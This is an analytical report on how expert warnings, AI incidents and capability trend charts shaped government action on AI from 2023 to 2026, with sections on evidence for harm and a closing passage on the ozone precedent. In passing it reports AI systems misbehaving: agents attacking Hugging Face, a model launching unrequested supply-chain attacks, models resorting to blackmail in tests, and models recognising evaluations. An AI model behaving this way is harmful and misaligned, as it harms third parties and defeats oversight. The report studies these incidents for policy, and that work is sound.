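In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested how concrete the harm in a warning should be. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 using 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and were worst or second worst in most demographic groups.

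This method ranks messages against one another, so one has to come last even if all of them work. Without a group that saw no message, the test can't show whether the extinction messages raised or lowered anyone's willingness to act. Its results are therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that catastrophic headlines raise concern. Focus groups also complicate the jobs result, because participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using everyday harms to mobilise the public, but people may find a theme compelling and still not contact a legislator.

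Other tests count even small changes in opinion as success. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* asked American and Dutch adults, before and after a message, how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. It counted any increase as an effect, so a person who moved from 5% to 6% counted the same as one who moved from 5% to 50%. People who answer the same question twice may also guess which answer the researchers hope for.

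All these participants were members of the public. ControlAI persuaded some legislators by warning of extinction, the theme that did worst in the message test. But the legislators could ask questions during its briefings, while the survey respondents saw only a sentence.

### Proposing an action

Meyer thinks the best warnings include something decision-makers can do today, ideally with a range of options. But an expert who proposes a measure that officials consider politically impossible can lose credibility, and officials may then doubt the danger as well as the remedy. Anyone who follows a warning about AI with a call for a worldwide ban takes this risk.

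Experts can also err by proposing only what seems feasible. Early in 2020, people in Britain considered a lockdown like those in China and Italy inconceivable, so nobody studied the option in depth until later. Meyer therefore advises people who give warnings to sometimes push for options that officials have ruled out.

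## How governments responded to AI warnings and AI trend charts, 2023 to 2026

The expert warnings of spring 2023 may explain some of the well-known steps governments took on AI that year, but the dates don't fit for others that people often credit to the warnings.

### Warnings and official steps in 2023

| Date | Warning | Official step |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Open letter calls for a six-month pause | |
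| 24 April | | UK announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton says he has left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers | |
| 4 May | | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of four AI companies |
| 16 May | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, tells senators the technology could go badly wrong | Senate subcommittee holds the hearing |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | |
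| 7 June | | UK announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 21 July | | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| 30 October | | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | | UK hosts the summit at Bletchley Park |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the pause letter to urge AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It also urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

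The British government announced its taskforce before Hinton's departure and the extinction statement, so it can't have been a response to either. Its original purpose was largely economic, since ministers wanted Britain to build and use its own AI models. The warnings may still have changed what it did. The chair the government chose in June, Ian Hogarth, was an investor who had written in April that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce then concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

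The White House had also started work on AI before the extinction statement. Harris hosted Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 May, and all four companies signed the July commitments. Biden's order built on two earlier documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, and a framework for managing AI risks, which the US standards agency published in January 2023.

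### The reasons officials gave

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address on 13 September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it in a speech on 26 October, a week before his summit. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet and that Britain would not rush to regulate. The statement helped him explain the summit, but he did not treat it as a reason for a law.

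Biden's order lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security, but doesn't mention extinction. It did, however, require companies to report on their most powerful models, including any that might escape human control through deception, which was one of the fears behind the warnings. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given Biden plenty more to worry about.

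The main rival explanation for all of this is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. By one estimate, it had 100 million users two months later. Officials could try it themselves. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the May hearing by playing a software clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The chatbot's popularity explains why politicians wanted to talk about AI in the spring of 2023 and why newspapers gave the warnings so much space.

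Experience with ChatGPT could explain why governments acted on AI at all, but it explains less well why the British government built a summit around loss of control and catastrophic misuse. Someone who had only used ChatGPT would more likely have worried about cheating, false information and jobs. Britain's choice of subject is therefore the strongest evidence that the warnings had an effect.

Governments chose testing, meetings and voluntary promises, which required little of the companies, over the more demanding measures that experts asked for. No government imposed a pause, and Congress didn't create the US agency that Altman recommended to license powerful models.

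### What lasted

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report on powerful models. In late 2026, three years after Democrats formed a working group on AI, Senator John Hickenlooper said there was "a perception that we haven't done anything" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

The US and British institutes that test AI models continued under new names. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British counterpart became the AI Security Institute. On 29 January 2026 a British minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords that the British institute had tested more than 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. In the same debate, Lord Clement-Jones complained that the government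 had promised binding regulation in July 2024 but had not produced a consultation or a draft law. On 16 July 2026 the answer to another question about AI legislation referred to a "regulation for growth Bill" and the institute's work, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its first full edition, in January 2025, described how fast companies were increasing the computing power used to train models and reported that experts disagreed about whether future progress would be slow or extremely rapid. By design, the report made no policy recommendations.

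### METR's trend in Washington

METR sent its findings on time horizons to the US government on 15 March 2025, four days before it published its chart. The Trump administration had asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) reported that the time horizon had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes, and projected that it would reach month-long tasks within another five years.

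When METR, the organisation behind the best-known trend chart, wrote to officials, it presented expert forecasts before the trend. It quoted two AI company executives, one of whom expected AI smarter than almost all people in 2026 or 2027. It also cited a survey in which experts saw more than a 10% chance that AI would surpass people at every task by 2028.

METR asked the government to help AI companies improve their security, write standards for measuring dangerous capabilities, track how far AI was automating AI research, and prepare for the possibility of requiring outside oversight above certain thresholds. The Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, included government testing for national security risks and better security at AI companies. But more than 10,000 people and organisations had responded to the request, and many wanted similar things. The plan doesn't mention time horizons,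 so there is no evidence in its text that METR's trend affected it.

The trend also came up in Congress, at a subcommittee hearing on 17 September 2025 (House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told members that the length of tasks AI could do doubled every four to seven months. He gave GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours and 17 minutes and said that two more doublings, or 8 to 14 months, would bring AI to a full working day. He did not mention that these figures are for a 50% chance of success.

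Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, first asked Hammond about energy and nuclear reactors. When she turned to the pace of AI, she raised Elon Musk's forecast that the "singularity" could come as early as 2026. Hammond defined this as the point when AI systems can build their own successors. He called 2026 "pretty aggressive" but expected something like it this decade. Shortly afterwards, another member, John McGuire, mistakenly attributed the 2026 prediction to Hammond. In these exchanges, members picked up a famous person's date more readily than a doubling time.

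Members at an earlier hearing, "Algorithms and Authoritarians", preferred vivid examples. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*, according to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about an Anthropic test in which an AI model tried to blackmail an engineer. Both were asking how an AI system might behave, which a chart of task length can't show.

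### Trend reports in the British Parliament

The British government has its own source of trend charts, the AI Security Institute. In December 2025 the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, partly to give governments a shared understanding of AI's capabilities. It reported that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, and that AI models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The institute's later figures for cyber tasks implied faster growth, with a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. This is close to METR's recent estimates, although few people had been timed on the longest tasks.

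The warnings of 2023 may therefore have contributed indirectly to official trend charts, because they helped turn the taskforce into a body that measures dangerous capabilities.

Ministers have cited the trends reported by the government's own institute without giving its numbers. On 26 January 2026, Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the institute had reported "a sharp rise in AI capabilities" over 18 months and that continued growth was almost certain, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). She used this to show that the government was watching closely, not to argue for a new law. Eight days later, a peer asked when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong cited expert opinion rather than the institute's measured trends, answering for the government that "some experts believe" AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

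In the debate on 29 January, Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Peers mentioned Hinton, Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Lord Strasburger cited a 2022 survey in which most AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Others mentioned a spying campaign that used Anthropic's AI, as well as tests in which models resorted to blackmail, but nobody gave a doubling time.

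Hunt quoted the AI Security Institute's December report, choosing its warning that people could irreversibly lose control of advanced AI rather than its growth rates. He and Baroness Foster both thanked ControlAI for its support. ControlAI's briefings rely on eminent names, so the speeches may partly reflect the material peers had received.

Three peers had heard the experts' warnings and agreed about the danger, but they doubted that other countries would cooperate with a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones accepted that a catastrophe was possible but thought an international moratorium unlikely while Trump was president. Lord Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would develop superintelligence first if Western countries stopped. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and wanted the government to consider giving the institute legal powers to test models instead.

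Peers have also quoted warnings from inside the state. The House of Lords Library reports that the question for an earlier Lords debate, on 8 January, was based on a remark by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that autonomous AI might evade human control. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records another peer citing the same official together with the spying campaign. Meyer found that foreign policy officials often prefer intelligence sources, which suggests why a spy chief might impress legislators who would pay less attention to a computer scientist, though the MI5 remark was itself a judgment.

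### Action before the Hugging Face attack

The Trump administration began to take more interest in powerful AI models in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The company said the model was so good at hacking that it would give access only to selected customers. At a House roundtable on 16 April, many members voiced concern about the announcement, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction".

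In early June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) described the order as "seemingly in reaction" to the cybersecurity risks of such models. By mid-July the administration was also deciding which organisations could use new models, two people told CNBC (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

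The administration seems to have responded to a claim about what current models could already do, rather than to the rate of improvement that a trend chart shows. A model that can break into banks today is a more immediate problem for a treasury secretary than one that may do a month's work in 2029. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was especially worried that errant models could damage the financial system, according to *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI*, an October analysis in Hindustan Times.

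### Incidents as a rival cause

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test earlier that month. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

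Lieu and Moran had probably written most of the bill already and used the attack to get attention for it. Two days is very little time to write a bill with cost and revenue thresholds, reporting deadlines and two levels of fines. The bill also might not have covered the attack, which began in a test and used an unreleased model. Under the bill, an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system that the company offers to others.

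The attack is more clearly connected to other steps. Senator Josh Hawley planned to investigate OpenAI's part in it and sent Altman 16 questions (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will also act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A specific failure is much easier to investigate than a trend because it gives officials a company, a date and people to question.

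Some steps that look like responses to the attack started earlier. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies to that summer's breaches. But Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), reported that the investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

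California's new laws also have earlier origins. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that legislators had introduced in early 2025: Senate Bill 813, on independent organisations to assess the risks of new models, and Assembly Bill 1405, on a register of AI auditors. The attack may have helped the bills pass their final votes, but it can't be why legislators wrote them. Neither law includes the shutdown requirement from another bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

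### The warnings of September 2026

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. LaCasse reports that people familiar with talks between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune told Semafor his resignation was the main reason for the safety bill the senators were working on. This is the most direct account from these four years of an expert warning leading legislators to draft a bill.

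This explanation comes from anonymous people close to the negotiations, who might have preferred a dramatic one. The resignation also came less than two months after OpenAI's disclosure. Senators who had spent the summer reading about AI agents that attacked a company may have taken Coxon more seriously than they would have a year earlier. If so, the incident made the warning more persuasive, and it makes little sense to credit the bill to only one of them.

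Senator Bernie Sanders planned a briefing for members of both parties that would have combined expert warnings with trend charts. The speakers were to include Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk expressed support. The heads of three competing companies rarely give the same warning, but their companies' behaviour gave legislators reasons to doubt it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given large sums to a political group that fought state regulation of AI.

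Despite the warnings, Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (15 September 2026). The next day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to pass a law before the November elections was "essentially shut".

### Trump's accord with the companies

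Trump refused to slow AI development. According to the Hindustan Times piece, he called the concerns a hoax and praised the companies for regulating themselves, although nearly eight in ten Americans wanted powerful AI slowed or halted. His advisers were divided. Bessent and Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, took the risks seriously. David Sacks, an investor who advises him on AI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia argued against regulation, telling him it could puncture the AI boom and let China get ahead.

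On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the audits. On 3 December they agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to aim to hold each board committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

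The accord's wording fits the incidents better than it fits the trend charts or the extinction warnings. The companies promised to monitor their models for hacking and for unexpected access to other computer systems, which is what had gone wrong at Hugging Face. Like the commitments of July 2023, the accord's published terms leave companies free to build more powerful models as quickly as they can, which was the main thing Amodei wanted governments and companies to change.

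### Voters and the December bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. In an exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as a major or crucial influence on their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers. Because the poll combined AI with data centers, it may have counted voters who were angry about electricity prices but had no opinion on superintelligence. Still, the result gives legislators a reason to act on AI even if no chart or expert has persuaded them.

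*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious federal bills on advanced AI by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities".

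This draft comes closer to METR's chart than any other official text described here, because limiting growth requires measuring it. But the chart may not have inspired the clause. Amodei and others had spent the autumn calling for a slower pace, and a legislator could have taken the idea from them. Its drafters may have got the goal from a warning and still need something like a time horizon to enforce it.

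Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Over that period, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about sixfold, and one that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold. Legislators who understood the trend might have chosen an earlier date, unless they thought a new regulator couldn't be ready sooner.

### Can this record separate charts from warnings?

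When the extinction statement was published in 2023, there was no comparable trend chart, because METR didn't publish its chart until March 2025. The events of 2023 show that governments can act after expert warnings without a famous trend chart, but not that a chart would have had less effect. Trump had replaced Biden by the time METR's chart appeared, so a comparison of the two periods couldn't separate the effect of the type of evidence from the effect of the change in president.

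From 2025 on, officials usually saw trend charts and expert warnings together. METR's submission included forecasts by executives, and Hammond followed METR's doubling times with a prediction from an Anthropic co-founder. News reports also combined the two and added incidents. For example, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* cites rogue cyberattacks and the companies' own warnings as reasons for Congress to act.

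Warnings are also more likely than charts to appear in public records. A peer with four minutes to speak can name a Nobel laureate in a few words but needs much longer to explain a time horizon. An official who studies a chart in a private briefing leaves no trace in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. So the fact that politicians rarely mention doubling times in speeches is good evidence that they find them hard to use in public, but only weak evidence that charts don't affect decisions.

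Citations can also make a source seem more influential than it was. Sunak quoted the extinction statement almost five months after announcing his summit, when he already had a position to explain. This strategic use of the statement can't show what first persuaded him.

Documents written before a decision would be better evidence. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued the Trump administration for the text of its voluntary framework for assessing new models. If the court also released the memos that led to the framework, researchers could see whether officials relied on capability measurements, expert advice or reports about Mythos.

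## What a rising AI capability curve does not prove

When Samuel Hammond told members of Congress that two more doublings would bring AI to tasks that take a person a full working day, he was forecasting what AI will be able to do, not whether it would be dangerous. An official who argues from METR's curve to a serious harm needs several more premises, each with its own evidence.

### From a test result to a harm

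| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The test measures the capability | Checks that high scores come from skill and not from cheating or memorised answers |
| The capability works outside the test | Trials with real users, real equipment or realistic computer networks |
| Someone misuses the system, or it misbehaves on its own | Records of attempted misuse, incident reports, and tests of what the system does unsupervised |
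| Safeguards fail | Deliberate attempts to get past them, and counts of how often real users succeed |
| Serious harm follows | Past cases, and studies of how well the victims could detect the damage, contain it and recover |

A trend chart helps with the first two rows at most. Outsiders can test what a model can do, but AI companies hold most of the data on how often people try to misuse it and how often safeguards stop them.

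Evidence for one premise often has no bearing on the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a cybersecurity evaluation in a simulated setting. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out attacks nobody had asked for, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. This is evidence that a system can misbehave on its own, as OpenAI's agents had already done at Hugging Face. But AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the test doesn't show how often safeguards would fail to stop it.

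Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year to cause some serious harm with AI. In half of them, they reach an unguarded model, meaning one whose safeguards are missing or have failed. The model then succeeds 5% of the time. All these numbers are invented. The number of harms is:

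harms per year = attempts × share that reach an unguarded model × success rate

Suppose people make 100 attempts a year to cause harm with AI, 5% of those attempts reach an unguarded model, and the model succeeds in half of the attempts that reach it. That gives 100 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 harms a year. If a new model succeeds 60% of the time and safeguards stay the same, harms rise to 3 a year. If better safeguards mean that only 2% of attempts reach an unguarded model, harms fall to 1.2 a year, even with the more capable model.

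A chart of the success rate would look the same in both cases, so an official can't tell from it whether to expect 30 harms or one.

The curve does show how much safeguards must improve. Success has risen twelvefold, so to keep harms at 2.5, the share of attempts that reach an unguarded model has to fall twelvefold, from 50% to about 4%. That limit has to hold across all models of similar ability, because criminals will look for the least guarded one. The number of attempts may also grow, since a tool that works 60% of the time will attract more people than one that works 5%.

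### Marginal risk

Some of these harms would have happened without AI. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools make possible. A person who could have found the same instructions with a search engine gains little from a chatbot that repeats them.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring "harmful capability uplift" as the ratio of how well people do a task with AI to how well they do it with ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means that AI adds nothing.

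Suppose that in the invented example, 4% of attempts with ordinary tools succeed, and that criminals who can't reach an unguarded model use those tools instead. The last column of the table shows only the harms that would not have happened without AI.

| Situation | Attempts that reach an unguarded model | Success rate with it | Harms involving AI | Harms AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
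| New model, same safeguards | 50 | 60% | 30 | 28 |
| New model, better safeguards | 2 | 60% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

With the old model, criminals would have caused 2 of the 2.5 harms involving AI anyway. With the new model and better safeguards, fewer harms involve AI, but AI causes nearly all of them. Harms from all causes rise slightly, from 4.5 to 5.1 a year, but an official who counted only incidents involving AI would think things had improved.

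Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the usual safety tests miss marginal risk. Benchmarks test the model without a user. Red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful output from a model, usually ends once the output appears, without anyone checking whether a person could use it or could have found it elsewhere. They recommend comparing what people can do with ordinary tools, what the AI can do alone, and what people can do with the AI.

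### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared people with and without AI. Leading AI models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, which raised fears that the models could help beginners make a dangerous virus. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were off.

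The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence, a safe stand-in for the work that worried the researchers, was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Four people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

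This doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

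Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, it suggests that these models did not make beginners several times more likely to succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect that safety studies should be able to detect.

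The written tests probably overstated what the models could do for beginners, because experts write the questions. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may miss a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and people who used them more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

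Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial didn't include trained biologists, who could catch a model's mistakes, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

### Software developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial of how AI affects software developers' productivity (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

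In the trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted cuts of almost 40%.

METR published its time horizon chart while this trial was under way. The two findings are compatible, because an AI system can get better at test tasks while still slowing down an expert who uses it. Most tasks on the chart are self-contained and scored only by a program. The developers in the trial worked on large projects that they knew very well and that had strict standards for new code. More than half of them had also never used Cursor, the trial's main AI tool.

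METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, as METR (2026) reported in February. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, since the 95% intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

The true benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that newer models probably do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. The earlier finding of a 19% slowdown is outdated as evidence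 about current AI.

People's own estimates are a poor substitute. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been.

Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR put the pace of the company as a whole at roughly double what it was before, but even that may be too high because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, as Infobae reported. Still, METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, which makes this some of the best evidence that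 skill on tests is now carrying over into real work.

### An attack on a simulated company network

Cybersecurity tests have also become more realistic. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to complete it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

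On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved Zero Energy. Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no login details, and had to take administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. AISI had not planted a route for the models to find, as it had in The Last Ones.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run typically cost $168 and took about 15 hours.

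The test left out much of what protects a real company:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- An important Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended.
- The network had no cloud services, which most companies now use.

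Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI thinks the models might have done better with a larger budget or a person guiding them.

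On this one network, the success rate rose from 0% with one OpenAI model to 100% with a later one, a bigger jump than the hypothetical rise from 5% to 60%. The result is strong evidence that the capability works in a fairly realistic setting, but it provides no evidence about how often criminals could get past the safeguards on the public versions or how often a security team would catch them.

AI may have done so much better in the cyber test than in the biology trial because an AI model can carry out a cyberattack itself, whereas a person has to do the laboratory work. But the models in the cyber test were also more than a year newer. A new laboratory trial with current models would help show which explanation matters more.

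### How much evidence policy needs

In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any mental task) are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. They conclude that policymakers should not act on these estimates.

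In the invented example, lowering the share of attempts that reach an unguarded model from 50% to 2% cut the number of harms by a factor of 25. If nobody knows that share, a forecast of harm is a guess, however precise it looks. This objection is weaker for cyberattacks, because officials now have both test results and real incidents to study.

Others want evidence of marginal risk before governments regulate. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds beyond those of other computer systems. Investors also draw the opposite lesson from the capability curve. In January 2026, two writers at the venture capital firm Sequoia called it the exponential to bet on.

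Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors also called for research on marginal risk in 2024, and wanted strong evidence before governments adopted policies that would be hard to reverse. Bommasani then helped lead the writing of a report that California's governor had requested in the month he vetoed a major AI bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. By that standard, an official can use the Zero Energy result without waiting for a company to suffer the same attack. The report recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which AI companies publish information about their systems and independent experts check it.

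Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. AI companies faced this choice in 2025, when several released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. The laboratory trial later suggested that models from that period helped beginners only modestly. That result doesn't make the safeguards a mistake, because the companies didn't have it when they had to decide, and they could loosen the safeguards later.

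*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before acting makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers tend to study whatever is easiest to measure. A good record can also be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

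Some rules, such as a ban on a particular use, limit what developers may do with AI, while others govern how developers work. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is also a good reason to require companies to register their models, assess the risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, because these rules produce the missing evidence and usually cost much less.

Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. These examples are less convincing than they seem because the danger turned out to be real in both cases, so they don't show how often such calls delayed unnecessary rules. Some of the proposed requirements, such as independent risk assessments, would also cost far more than filling in a registration form. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do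 many of these things.

Their proposal also partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. An official doesn't need to know the probability of catastrophe to require incident reports, and the reports would help estimate unknown numbers like those in the example, such as how many people attempt misuse and how many get past the safeguards. Blocking a model's release is a more drastic step and needs stronger evidence that safeguards would fail and that serious harm would follow. But incident reports help little with a catastrophe that has never happened, so officials still have to rely on tests, simulations and expert judgment for that risk.

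## The Antarctic ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

The expert warning about the ozone layer came eleven years before the trend chart, whereas in the AI record the two mostly reached officials together. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation, including wavelengths that can cause cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up there, break apart and release chlorine. Other scientists had recently proposed that chlorine destroys ozone. No measurement yet showed any ozone loss, but the warning came with a call for a boycott, according to IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025).

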